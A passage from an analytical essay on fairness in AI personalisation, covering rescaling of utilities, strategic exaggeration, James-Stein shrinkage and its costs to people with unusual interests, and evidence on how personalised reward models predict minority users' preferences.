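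Ana's and Ben's true utilities are already equally spread out, so rescaling them to equal spread would change nothing, and Ana would keep 1.8 times Ben's influence on the AI's weighted sum. But the AI's estimates of those utilities have standard deviations of about 0.95 for Ana and 0.71 for Ben. Ben's estimated utilities vary less because the AI is unsure what he wants, so it usually expects the window to make little difference to him. Rescaling the estimates to equal spread multiplies Ben's by 1.34 relative to Ana's, which reduces her influence from 1.8 times his to 1.34 times.

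Variance normalisation therefore corrects some of the inequality if the AI applies it to estimates, and none if the AI applies it to true utilities. It can't correct all of the inequality because it equalises the total spread of the estimates, including the part that comes from noise. Noise accounts for half of the spread in the estimates for Ben and a tenth of the spread in those for Ana.

Rescaling is also a crude correction because it magnifies flat estimates equally, whether they are flat because the AI knows little about the person or because the person doesn't care. If the AI had almost no evidence about someone, with a reliability of 0.01, it would multiply that person's estimates by 9.5 relative to Ana's, and 99% of their spread would be noise. The scale would also shift every time the person answered a question. MacAskill and colleagues have a similar worry about scales that change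 as a decision-maker learns, because someone might have to choose an option knowing they would later wish they had chosen another. They prefer to base the scale on fixed prior probabilities.

AI developers already use this kind of rescaling in training. In a common method, a language model produces several responses to a request, and the developer divides differences in their rewards by the standard deviation of those rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a problem with this method when the rewards are averages of several people's opinions. If 40 people recommend films and one generated list contains a film that only one of them named, the rewards hardly vary. Dividing by their small standard deviation can then give that one person's suggestion as much force as a film that all 40 named. The paper describes this as a worst case.

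Rescaling can also help people with less common preferences. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that the standard method gives weaker or noisier training signals for preferences that are rarer, noisier or less variable. They rescale each reward by subtracting the average of past rewards for users with similar preferences and dividing by the standard deviation of those past rewards. In a test where a model had to pick a user's next film from four candidates, this raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8%. This is only indirect evidence about influence over a shared decision, because the improvement is an average over all users and the model could make a different prediction for each.

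### Exaggeration, disclosure and silence

So far, Ana and Ben have answered honestly. But if the AI takes their answers at face value and averages its estimates, each can gain by exaggerating. Among strategies that multiply every answer by the same number, doubling is best for either person, whatever the other does, because it cancels the halving that comes from sharing the decision.

| | Expected loss, Ana / Ben | Total |
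|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.450 / 0.850 | 1.30 |
| Only Ben doubles his answers | 0.825 / 0.725 | 1.55 |
| Only Ana doubles her answers | 0.225 / 1.525 | 1.75 |
| Both double their answers | 0.600 / 1.400 | 2.00 |

If both exaggerate, both end up worse off than if both were honest. Ana also gains more than Ben from exaggerating alone (0.225 compared with 0.125) because the AI relies more on her answers. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, find the same pattern when many parties contribute to a shared average. A party far enough from the average gains by magnifying its report, but when everyone does this, everyone's error rises. They propose payments that make honesty worthwhile, though payments would be a strange fit for a household setting its thermostat.

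The full correction would change these temptations but not remove them. Ana would do best to multiply her answers by 2.8 instead of 2, and Ben would do best to multiply his by about 1.6. Rescaling utilities doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong notes that any such method is vulnerable to lying if it avoids both dictatorship and options that are worse for everyone.

Capping how far people can exaggerate limits the damage. Renault and Trannoy (2011) studied strategic voters who each choose a number between two fixed limits, where the outcome is the average of their choices. If the true preferences of a large electorate average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the outcome stays within about 0.2 of that average.

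The usual remedy is to take the median, because someone who already wants a higher setting than the median can't raise it by asking for a still higher one. The median is useful only with at least three people. If a third person joins the room and the AI knows them as well as it knows Ana, averaging the three estimates gives Ben an influence of 0.17 and the others 0.30 each. Taking the median narrows the gap only a little, giving Ben about 0.19 and the others about 0.28 each.

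An AI may also be least protected against misreporting by the people it knows least. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people whose ratings train a shared AI system. It shows that a single dishonest rater can ruin the result of an existing method. It also shows that any method under which honesty is always best can, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best possible policy, where k is the number of raters. The paper's own method uses a median and makes honesty approximately best under certain assumptions, but its limit on the gain from lying is looser when a rater's data are few or cover the options badly.

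Honest disclosure has better effects than exaggeration, but it also shifts influence. Under equal weights, a second answer from Ben would lower his expected loss from 0.85 to about 0.73 and raise Ana's from 0.45 to 0.49. The total would fall, but Ana would have a small reason to prefer that he not give it. Both would also have a reason to tell the AI more than they otherwise would, since part of what each gains is a loss to the other. Someone who values privacy and says nothing would do worst. If Ben gave no answers, his expected loss would be about 1.23, compared with 1 if the AI ignored everyone's answers and used the population average.

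The full correction removes this conflict over disclosure. A second answer from Ben would then lower each person's expected loss from 0.68 to 0.62, so Ana would want him to give it. But Ben would gain only half as much from answering as he does under equal weights, which is a drawback if he was already reluctant.

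## What estimates drawn toward the average do to unusual people

Shrinkage pulls the AI's estimates of people's interests toward the population average. This makes the AI more accurate about most of the people it knows little about, but less accurate about a minority whose interests are unusual.

### Why the best estimate leans on other people

Suppose many people have each given the AI one answer. Some of those who answered 2 have an interest of 2 or more, but interests near the average are much more common, so many of them want something closer to 1 and answered too high by chance. Since one answer gives a reliability of 0.5, the average interest of those who answered 2 is 1. The AI's expected squared error for these people is 0.5 if it acts on 1, and 1.5 if it acts on their answer of 2. Over everyone who has given one answer, the expected squared error is 0.5 with shrinkage and 1 without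 it.

This argument assumes that the AI knows how interests vary in the population. The statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein proved a more surprising result that doesn't need this assumption. Let each of k people give one answer, xᵢ, which equals that person's interest plus independent normal noise with variance 1. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, use a version of the James-Stein estimator that pulls every answer toward the average answer, x̄:

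estimate for person i = x̄ + (1 − (k − 3) / V) × (xᵢ − x̄)

Here V is the sum of the squared distances between the answers and their average, so the pull is weaker when the answers are more spread out. With at least four people, the expected total squared error is lower than if we took every answer at face value, whatever the people's true interests are. Taking the answers at face value gives an expected total of k. With shrinkage, the expected total is at most

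k − (k − 3)² / (k − 3 + D)

where D is the sum of the squared distances between people's true interests and the average interest. If 18 people all want the same thing, the total falls from 18 to 3 or less. If they want very different things, the saving is small, but there is always some. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, considers this the most striking result in statistical theory since the Second World War.

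The guarantee covers only total error. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, explain that no method can beat the raw answer for every individual, and that the James-Stein estimator trades some people's errors against others'. They apply it to the results of heart bypass surgery at ten New York hospitals. Shrinking the scores toward the average cuts the estimated total error by more than half, but it pulls the best hospital's score from 2.05 down to 0.64. Morris and Lysy ask whether hospital administrators would agree to weight every hospital's errors equally in this trade. The guarantee would fail if some hospitals' errors were weighted heavily enough relative to others'.

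The guarantee also depends on knowing everyone equally well. According to Morris and Lysy, keeping the guarantee when precision varies a lot would require pulling the least precise estimates the least toward the average, which is backwards. So an AI that serves both Ana and Ben can't rely on the theorem. It has to assume that their interests come from a population with a certain average and spread, as the reliability formula does.

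### Error at different distances from the average

For a person whose interest is at distance d from the average, and whom the AI knows with reliability r,

expected squared error = (1 − r)² d² + r(1 − r)

The first term comes from the pull toward the average. The second comes from the noise that remains in the estimate.

| Distance from the average | One answer, with / without shrinkage | Nine answers, with / without shrinkage |
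|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 / 1 | 0.09 / 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 / 1 | 0.10 / 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.25 / 1 | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| 3 | 2.50 / 1 | 0.18 / 0.11 |

Among people who have given one answer, as Ben has, shrinkage hurts only those more than about 1.73 standard deviations from the average. They are roughly 8% of this group but bear about 24% of its total error. Among people the AI knows as well as Ana, the threshold is lower, at about 1.45, so shrinkage hurts about 15%. But it adds only about 0.02 to the error for someone 2 standard deviations from the average.

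Having few answers from someone also increases the error more the further that person is from the average. With one answer instead of nine, the error is about three times as large for someone exactly at the average and nearly ten times as large for someone at a distance of 2. Ben's short record would therefore matter much more if he wanted something unusual.

The AI's best estimate of 1 is right on average for people who *answer* 2, but it is too low for people who *want* 2. Their answers average 2, so the AI's estimates of them average only 1. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, connect this to the two lines that can be fitted to a plot of measurements and true values, one predicting the true value from the measurement and the other predicting the measurement from the true value. The AI sees only answers, so it has good reason to use the first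 line. But someone who knows they want 2 can predict that the AI will probably guess too low.

### Roberto Clemente's batting average

In the best-known example, Efron and Morris used the James-Stein estimator to predict the batting averages of 18 baseball players for the rest of the 1970 season, based on each player's first 45 official attempts. A batting average is the share of those attempts that end in a hit. They included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected an extreme case to make the method perform worse.

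| Player | First 45 attempts | Prediction with shrinkage | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.200 |

Shrinkage improved the predictions for 15 of the 18 players and cut the total squared error by a factor of 3.5, measured on a scale that makes the noise about equal for everyone. Clemente was one of the three players for whom it did worse, but both predictions for him were bad. His raw average was 0.054 too high, and the shrunken estimate was 0.056 too low.

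Thurman Munson's case supports shrinkage. He was also an exceptional hitter, but his early results were misleading. After 45 at-bats he looked like one of the worst hitters in the group, yet over the rest of the season only Clemente did better. Moving his estimate toward the average roughly halved its error, from 0.138 to 0.072.

Efron called this the "Clemente problem". He argued that baseball fans already knew from earlier seasons how good Clemente was, so the method gave too much weight to the records of less talented players. In *Rejoinder*, Efron (2010) imagines that the 18 averages are cure rates for experimental drugs against a terrible disease. Lowering the best drug's rate from 0.400 to 0.294 (a figure from a slightly different calculation) would then seem much less acceptable. The drug would still rank first, because shrinkage keeps the order when every drug has the same number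 of trials. But it might fail a fixed standard for approval, or rank below a drug with a longer record.

### Limiting the pull

When one person is exceptional, the James-Stein estimator pulls everyone's estimate less strongly toward the average. *Partial exchangeability of the prior via shuffling* (2014) shows this by giving Clemente 20 hits in his first 45 attempts instead of 18. The players' batting averages become more spread out, so the estimator weakens its pull on all 18 players, including the ordinary ones who benefit from it. An alternative estimator in the same paper largely treats Clemente separately from the others.

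Efron and Morris offer a more targeted remedy, the limited translation rule, which caps how far the estimate may move from what the person said. With a population average of 0, an average answer of ȳ and a cap of c, the estimate is

- r × ȳ, if this moves the answer by c or less
- ȳ moved toward 0 by exactly c, otherwise

In the baseball data, a cap of about 0.68 standard deviations of the noise raised Clemente's prediction from 0.290 to 0.351, close to his actual 0.346. It also reduced the largest expected error any player could face from 4.60 to 1.52, while keeping 80% of the method's expected savings. But it worsened Munson's prediction, lowering it from 0.244 to 0.218, because the rule protects people whose *answers* are extreme, whether or not their interests are. Total error also rose, although a looser cap reduced it slightly.

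Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, instead start by limiting the expected error for any individual, whatever that person's true interest. They then minimise the average error within that limit, following a proposal from 1952. This is equivalent to allowing for some share of the population to come from the worst possible distribution. When the prior is normal, a simplified version of their method gives exactly the limited translation rule.

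The other main remedy is to change the prior. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the Clemente problem to the combination of squared error and a normal prior, which makes the AI shrink every answer by the same proportion. Under a normal prior, very unusual people are extremely rare, so the AI attributes much of an extreme answer to noise. They suggest priors with heavier tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, which make exceptional people more likely. If Ben answers 4, a normal prior gives an estimate of 2, while a Cauchy prior that puts the middle half of people in the same range gives about 3.4. If he answers 1, the Cauchy prior shrinks his answer slightly more, to 0.43 instead of 0.5.

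The next table compares these remedies for people who have given one answer, assuming that interests really are normally distributed.

| Rule | Error at distance 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | Average error | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 0.25 / 0.50 / 1.25 / 2.50 | 0.50 | No limit |
| Pull capped at 1 | 0.28 / 0.56 / 1.23 / 1.78 | 0.53 | 2 |
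| Pull capped at 0.5 | 0.45 / 0.69 / 1.07 / 1.22 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| Cauchy prior | 0.26 / 0.60 / 1.31 / 1.77 | 0.55 | About 1.8 |

The loose cap and the Cauchy prior add little error for typical people, but they help only people very far from the average. Someone at a distance of 2 gains almost nothing from the loose cap and does slightly worse with the Cauchy prior, because a single answer from them often doesn't look extreme. The tighter cap does help at that distance, but it nearly doubles the error for a person at the average. Koenker and Gu's simulations with a similar population show the same trade-off. Average error rose from about 0.50 to 0.53 when they prepared for 5% of the population to be badly behaved, and to 0.69 when they prepared for 40%. By their formula, preparing for 40% instead of 5% lowers the highest possible error from about 2 to 1.15.

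A second answer would help the person at a distance of 2 more than any cap would. With ordinary shrinkage, it would lower that person's expected error from 1.25 to 0.67, and it would also slightly lower the error for a person at the average. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the short record, which no choice of rule can remove.

A heavy-tailed prior can improve total accuracy if exceptional people are more common than a normal distribution implies. In Pericchi and Perez's reanalysis of the baseball data, a Cauchy prior raised the prediction for Clemente to 0.314 and lowered the total squared error by 5%. This is weak evidence, since there were only 18 players and Efron and Morris had picked one of them for being exceptional. The normal prior scored better on two standard methods for choosing between models, but only marginally.

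An extreme answer can also be a mistake. Koenker and Gu find that if the noise, rather than the population, has heavy tails, the AI should discount extreme answers *more*. So how the AI should treat one strange answer from Ben depends on whether unusual people or careless answers are more common.

### Counting errors about unusual people more heavily

Pericchi and Perez also show that changing the prior can have exactly the same effect as changing the weights. This may seem to conflict with the earlier result that multiplying Ben's loss by ten makes no difference in personal service. But that weight was the same whatever Ben turned out to want. Suppose instead that an error counts for w(θ), which is larger when the person's true interest is further from the average. The AI doesn't know θ, so its best estimate becomes

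E[w(θ) × θ] / E[w(θ)]

where both expectations use everything the AI knows about the person. This moves the estimate away from the average, because the AI now has more to lose if the person is exceptional and it fails to notice. With a suitable choice of w, an AI with a normal prior will act exactly as if it had a Cauchy prior.

Two designers could therefore build AIs that behave identically, one believing that unusual people are common and the other that errors about unusual people matter more. A defender of equal weights can accept the first reason, which is a claim about the facts, but not the second. Someone who gives priority to the worst off has some grounds to accept the second, because people far from the average tend to get the worst service. Neither reason determines how strong the protection should be, and Koenker and Gu acknowledge that choosing such settings is still delicate.

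### Similar service for people with different interests

Shrinkage also makes the AI treat people it knows little about as more alike than they are. If two people's interests differ by 2, the service they get will differ by 1.8 on average if each has given nine answers, but only by 1 if each has given one answer. If neither has given any answers, they get identical service.

About 8% of people have interests more than 1.73 standard deviations from the average. The AI provides service that far from the average to about 7% of people who have given nine answers, but to only 1.4% of those who have given one. Anyone who inferred people's tastes from the AI's choices would conclude that the newcomers are nearly all alike.

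The baseball predictions have the same feature. They range only from 0.239 to 0.290, while the players' actual averages for the rest of the season ranged from 0.200 to 0.346. The narrow range is reasonable if the goal is to minimise total error, since a wider one would mostly have exaggerated differences due to luck. But it does not show how much the players differed.

The same is true of an AI's service. An individual who gets a bland recommendation may reasonably accept it as a safe guess. The loss is easier to see across a group of newcomers, who may have interests as varied as those of the AI's long-standing users but get a much narrower range of service.

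### Pulling toward a subgroup instead

If the AI knows something else about Ben, such as his age or native language, it can pull its estimate toward the average for people like him. Morris and Lysy describe the general method, which replaces the overall average with a prediction based on each case's known characteristics.

Suppose the population consists of two equally large groups, whose average interests are 0.6 and −0.6. The variance within each group is 0.64, so the variance for the whole population is still 1. Ben belongs to the first group and has given one answer. Using the group averages lowers the expected error over everyone who has given one answer from 0.50 to 0.39, but it doesn't help everyone in Ben's group.

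| True interest of a member of Ben's group | Error when pulled toward the population | Error when pulled toward the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

Using the group average helps people who are unusual in the population but closer to their group's norm. It hurts people who are unusual for their group, including some whose interests are ordinary in the wider population. About a quarter of the group's members do worse. The AI also gives less weight to what each person says. For Ben's own answer, the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.39. This is the best response if the group averages are right, but even then Ben might complain of stereotyping because his answer counts for less.

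The practice is indefensible if the statistics are wrong. Suppose the two groups don't differ, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An AI that believes the figures above would then have an expected error of 0.66 but report one of 0.39. If it had ignored the groups, its expected error would have been 0.50.

Ignoring real groups can be just as harmful. In one of Koenker and Gu's simulations, half of the population is at −2 and half at 2, so nobody is near the overall average. Ordinary shrinkage toward that average gives an expected error of 0.80. A method that estimated the shape of the population from 1,000 answers, without any group labels, had an error of 0.28. The second method appeals to people worried about stereotypes, because the AI places Ben in a group by his own answer, not by his age or language. It works less well when the groups overlap, as the two groups do in the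 example above.

Statistical theory doesn't determine which group's average a person's estimate should be drawn toward. Efron describes a study that compared brain scans of dyslexic and other children at 15,443 locations. An analysis of all the locations together found 198 notable differences. When he analysed the two halves of the brain separately, he found 281 in the front half and none in the back, although the division was arbitrary. He thinks the field needs a theory of how relevant group data are to individual estimates. Without one, a developer can still test whether a group average improves predictions for new people, including members of the group who differ from its norm.

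### Whether the rule can wrong the exceptional person

One can defend shrinkage much as Harsanyi defended equal weights, by arguing that people who didn't know how unusual they were would choose it. But people often know that their interests are unusual. Someone who knows they are at a distance of 2 would prefer the AI not to shrink, and an argument that requires ignoring this knowledge may not persuade them.

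The defender's better reply is that the AI can't tell who these people are. If someone answers 2, there is only about a 15% chance that their interest is far enough from the average for shrinkage to hurt people like them. The chance is about 37% for an answer of 3, and it passes 50% only for answers above about 3.5. Taking every fairly unusual answer at face value would therefore serve many ordinary people worse to protect a few exceptional ones.

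The burden may also be spread more widely than it seems. If the AI estimates 20 independent interests for each person, about 82% of people will be beyond the 1.73 threshold on at least one. Most people would then lose from shrinkage on some interests and gain on many more. But real interests are not independent. Someone from a culture that is rare among the AI's users may be far from the average on many interests and lose from shrinkage on each of them.

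Vassend and colleagues stress that the James-Stein result holds even for unrelated quantities. Efron and Morris added the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the baseball players' numbers, and shrinking all 19 numbers toward their common average still lowers the expected total error. Vassend and colleagues conclude that whether to minimise the total error or the error in each part is a pragmatic choice that depends on one's goals, a view they call holistic pragmatism.

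That choice is harder to defend when the parts are people. If the AI pulls its estimate of Ben's interests toward the average because other people's interests are evidence about his, it is trying to estimate his accurately. But if their interests tell it nothing about his, and it pulls the estimate only to lower the total error, it accepts a worse estimate for Ben in exchange for better estimates for others. Ben could reasonably object to that in personal service, where his interests and theirs don't otherwise conflict. An AI that treats its prior as a real belief about people won't make this trade because, as Vassend and colleagues point out, it will estimate two quantities separately if it thinks they are unrelated, even when its goal is to minimise the total error.

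So a rule that is best on average doesn't wrong an exceptional person merely by misjudging them. It can wrong them if it ignores evidence that sets them apart, as when a forecaster has data from Clemente's earlier seasons but leaves it out. High stakes can also make an average-based guess unacceptable, which is the concern behind the right to be an exception.

The AI should also let people correct it. Suppose it tells Ben what it is about to do, and he replies that he really does want something unusual. If he has thought about it, his reply will probably be less noisy than his first answer. A reply with a noise variance of 0.1 would raise the AI's reliability from 0.5 to 0.92, and the expected error at a distance of 2 would fall from 1.25 to about 0.10. If the AI treated this reply as no more reliable than his first answer, Ben would have a much stronger complaint than he had about its first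 guess.

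## How unequally current personalised AI models predict what users want

Current AI models can predict some people's choices much less accurately than others'. The largest measured gaps affect people with rare preferences, though most of the evidence for these gaps comes from simulated users. Models also predict poorly when they have only a short record of a user, but that is a separate problem and needs a different remedy.

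### How a personalised reward model learns

To train a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The model gives each response a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(the user prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. If one leads by 2, its probability is 88%. Training minimises the sum of −log(probability the model gave to the user's actual choice) over all recorded choices. A personalised reward model also receives information about the user, such as a few earlier choices, so it can score the same response differently for different people.

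Every recorded choice has equal weight in this sum, but most of the choices come from people with common preferences. Suppose 85% of users prefer formal answers, 15% prefer casual ones, and the model can't tell the two groups apart. The sum is smallest when the formal answer's score is about 1.73 higher than the casual answer's, which gives the formal answer a probability of 85%. The model then ranks the formal answer first for everyone, which is correct for the 85% but wrong for the other 15%.

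A user's history helps a model predict what they want, but the model needs more history to detect a rare preference. Suppose users choose according to their type 80% of the time. After one casual choice, the probability that the user belongs to the minority who prefer casual is only 41%, so even an ideal model would still predict "formal".

| Earlier choices per user | Correct for minority users | Correct for majority users |
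|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 64% | 96% |
| 4 | 82% | 97% |
| 10 | 97% | 99% |

This is shrinkage again, with two types of people instead of a continuous range. In actual training, one set of parameters also has to serve everybody. When the AI made separate decisions for Ana and Ben, the weight it gave each of them didn't matter. Training a shared model is more like setting the thermostat they share, so the weight given to each person's data can affect how well the model predicts that person's choices.

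### Simulated users with rare preferences

*PAFO* measures the effect on two datasets. In both, every user has 20 recorded choices for training, so the minority's records are as long as the majority's.

The first dataset, Personal-LLM, has eight responses to each prompt, scored by ten existing reward models. *PAFO* simulates 100 users by giving each a random set of weights on the ten scores. Its settings put nearly all of a user's weight on a single reward model. *PAFO* treats each user as preferring the response with the highest weighted score to the one with the lowest. A user's support rate is how often the other users would make the same choices, and the minority is the 15 users with the lowest rates.

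The second dataset, DSP, has answers in five styles. *PAFO* simulates 500 users, of whom 60% prefer an academic style and 25% a business style. The minority is the remaining 15%, split evenly among the other three styles. Each choice is between an answer in the user's favourite style and one in a style picked at random from the other four.

The comparison includes a standard reward model and three personalised ones. VPL and GPO infer a user's preferences from examples, while P-RLHF, which *PAFO* builds on, learns a set of numbers for each user. Two further baselines are meant to make training fairer: reweighting gives minority choices slightly more weight, and regularisation penalises differences between users. All figures are percentages of choices predicted correctly.

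| Method | Personal-LLM, minority / majority | DSP, minority / majority |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 56.67 / 87.88 | 31.47 / 78.76 |
| VPL | 50.33 / 86.71 | 30.91 / 77.18 |
| GPO | 34.00 / 88.82 | 33.73 / 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 / 89.29 | 69.67 / 78.40 |
| Regularisation | 71.33 / 90.06 | 69.13 / 78.98 |
| Reweighting | 73.33 / 90.12 | 72.73 / 76.38 |
| *PAFO* | 75.00 / 91.06 | 74.47 / 78.72 |

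The standard model correctly predicts 31.47% of the DSP minority's choices, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because it has learned to rank the styles other people prefer higher. A model that always ranked the two common styles above the three rare ones would be right for 25% of minority choices, which isn't far from the observed figure.

Personalisation alone doesn't reliably help. On Personal-LLM, VPL and GPO predict minority choices worse than the standard model does, even though they are designed to learn individual differences. P-RLHF does much better but still leaves a 19-point gap there.

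### From specialist models to a single model

*PAFO* starts with a P-RLHF model trained on all users' choices, which serves as the specialist for the majority. It then creates minority specialists by further training copies of this model on minority users' choices alone. Separate specialists would be awkward to use because the developer usually doesn't know which group a new user belongs to.

The last step is distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of others. The final model starts as a copy of a minority specialist. For each recorded choice, it learns from what the user chose and from the probability that the specialist for that user's group gave. Group labels are needed only during training. Afterwards, the model uses the user's history and the numbers it has learned for that user.

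In one example, a user who likes a literary style prefers a rhyming answer about job hunting to a plainer one. P-RLHF scores the rhyming answer 3.77 lower, which implies a 2% chance that the user would choose it. The distilled model scores it 0.66 higher, which implies a 66% chance.

*PAFO* describes the result as a Pareto improvement, in which some group gains and no group loses. This is true against all six baselines on Personal-LLM and against four of the six on DSP, where the majority does slightly better under the standard model (78.76%) and regularisation (78.98%) than under the new method (78.72%). The shortfall against the standard model hardly matters in practice, since it amounts to about four choices in 8,500 if each user has 20 test choices.

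A more serious limitation is that the claim concerns averages for groups. Average accuracy for the majority can rise while some of its members get worse predictions. Someone who requires that no *person* get worse predictions would need to see how accuracy changed for individual users.

The advantage over simple reweighting is also less certain than the table suggests. On Personal-LLM, the minority has 15 users with 20 test choices each, so 75.00% means 225 correct predictions out of 300. Reweighting got 220, and a difference of five could easily be luck. The reweighting counted minority choices at most 1.3 times as much as majority ones, though giving the two groups equal total weight would have required a factor of about 5.7. Among the settings for reweighting and regularisation that improved fairness, *PAFO* chose those that best preserved majority accuracy. The results therefore don't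 show how much a stronger correction could have helped the minority.

### Rare preferences are not the same as scarce data

The specialists provide the clearest evidence that rarity can cause poor predictions even when people's records are equally long. On Personal-LLM, the minority specialist predicts 86.67% of minority choices correctly, close to the 89.29% that P-RLHF achieves for the majority. On DSP, it predicts 82.73% of minority choices correctly. So these users' choices can be predicted much better from records of this length. But the specialist predicts majority choices poorly, with accuracy of 74.47% on Personal-LLM and 49.41% on DSP.

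For the minority, the final model closes only about 29% of the gap between P-RLHF and the specialist on Personal-LLM, and 37% on DSP. A developer could in principle close the rest, though perhaps only by knowing each user's group and keeping separate models.

*Aplaud* tests the effect of scarce data by training on less data from the same people. Its model predicts people's answers to survey questions using shared parameters and a small correction for each person. When trained on only a tenth of each person's training data, it was less accurate than a model without personalisation, by about 2 points on a survey about gender and leadership and about 3 points on one about trust in science.

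The two problems can combine. In the survey on trust in science, shorter records apparently did most harm to predictions of uncommon answers. When *Aplaud* kept 60% of each person's data, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.6%, but macro-F1, which counts rare answers as heavily as common ones, fell from 0.73 to 0.50. With a tenth of the data, macro-F1 was still 0.50, compared with 0.45 without personalisation.

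These participants were the 200 people with the highest response rates in each survey. The experiment isolates the effect of having less data about a person, but it doesn't describe typical users who answer few questions, because they may differ from these participants in other ways.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern with real users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Its personalised model was right 59.8% of the time with one earlier choice per user, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth brought no further improvement. A reward model trained on the same population without personalisation was right 67.2% of the time, so it would probably have served users with only one or two recorded choices better.

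Short records and rare preferences call for different remedies. When a user has a short record but common preferences, the AI can safely rely on the population's preferences until it learns more. A user with rare preferences needs a model that can represent those preferences, and a longer record may help little if training largely ignored people like them. Many people will have both problems, for instance because they speak a language that few users speak and soon give up on a system that serves them badly.

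### Contrary evidence from real users

Zhang and colleagues' model seems to avoid favouring large groups. It writes a description of the user and a list of criteria for the current request, then scores the responses by those criteria. The researchers tested it on PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots, and sorted the users' inferred preferences into groups of 18 to 930 test choices. Average accuracy was 65.32% when every choice counted equally and 65.21% when every group did. These averages differ only if the model predicts larger groups better or worse than smaller ones, so group size apparently made little difference.

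Accuracy still ranged from 58.06% to 75.08% across groups, but this doesn't show that the model served some groups worse. A typical group had only about 105 choices, so luck alone could shift its accuracy by 4 or 5 points, and the standard deviation across groups was 4.0 points.

A much larger reward model without personalisation did less well on the same test, scoring 63.4% when every choice counted equally but only 60.6% when every group counted equally. This suggests that the larger model was biased towards larger groups and that the newer method helped to remove that bias.

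However, the groups come from the model's own descriptions of users. If the model fails to detect someone's unusual preference, it may put that person in a large group of ordinary users, and the comparison will miss the problem. A small group may also differ from others mainly in emphasis, whereas the minorities in *PAFO* are people whose choices conflict with most other people's, which is a harder test. The PRISM users also came from a version of the dataset filtered for people whose choices seemed suitable for personalisation.

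*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks at individuals instead of groups. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns a starting point from which the model can adapt to a new user after a few choices. During training, it gives more weight to users whose choices it still predicts badly. The researchers tested it on 1,287 PRISM users, with about six conversations each, half for training and half for testing.

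For users included in training, accuracy averaged 64.8%, but it was only 37.9% for the worst-served tenth, below the 50% that guessing would score. This is weaker evidence of inequality than it looks, because the worst-served users are identified by their test results, and with short tests some people will score badly by chance. The last row below shows what would happen if the model had the same 64.8% chance of being right about every choice and each person had ten test choices, a number assumed for illustration.

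| | Worst 10% of users | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 37.9% | 43.4% | 52.8% |
| Without extra weight for badly predicted users | 37.5% | 43.0% | 52.5% |
| Luck alone, ten test choices each | 37.0% | 43.5% | 52.5% |

Luck alone could therefore produce almost exactly the reported figures. If people had many more test choices, luck would explain less of the shortfall, but the figures by themselves don't show that some people were harder to predict than others.

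Giving extra weight to badly predicted users also had little effect. It raised accuracy by 0.4 points for the worst-predicted tenth of users and 0.3 points overall, but accuracy for that tenth typically varied by 1.3 points between repetitions. Concentrating the extra weight on an even smaller share of users lowered overall accuracy without helping the worst-predicted users.

The same experiments suggest that sparse data limits personalisation for everyone. On PRISM, most rival personalised methods did no better than a model without personalisation, which scored 64.3%. Cai and colleagues' method improved on that by only about half a point, or one point with a stronger base model. Personalisation that helps everyone so little can't create much inequality, but the average score doesn't show how well the model without personalisation serves people with uncommon preferences.

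### Tracking uncertainty and filling gaps

Some methods try to account for uncertainty about a user's preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user by a probability distribution instead of a single estimate. Clearer choices count for more, and the distribution narrows as choices accumulate, much as the AI's uncertainty about Ana falls with each answer. The method then compares the user with a set of shared preference styles, such as a taste for formality, and gives more weight to the styles that fit best.

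When a user's weights are spread over styles that disagree, the method predicts less confidently. Suppose one style scores response A three points above response B, another scores it one point below, and the user's weight is split equally between them. A's average lead is one point, which would ordinarily imply a 73% chance that the user prefers A, but the method lowers this to about 65%.

Lee and colleagues report better average accuracy than their baselines on three datasets, but their method also gives uncertain predictions less weight in training, so people whom the model can't place clearly may contribute less to the shared styles. Cai and colleagues do nearly the opposite and give badly predicted users more weight. Discounting such users makes sense if their choices are mostly noise, but it could keep the model from learning their preferences if these are rare yet consistent.

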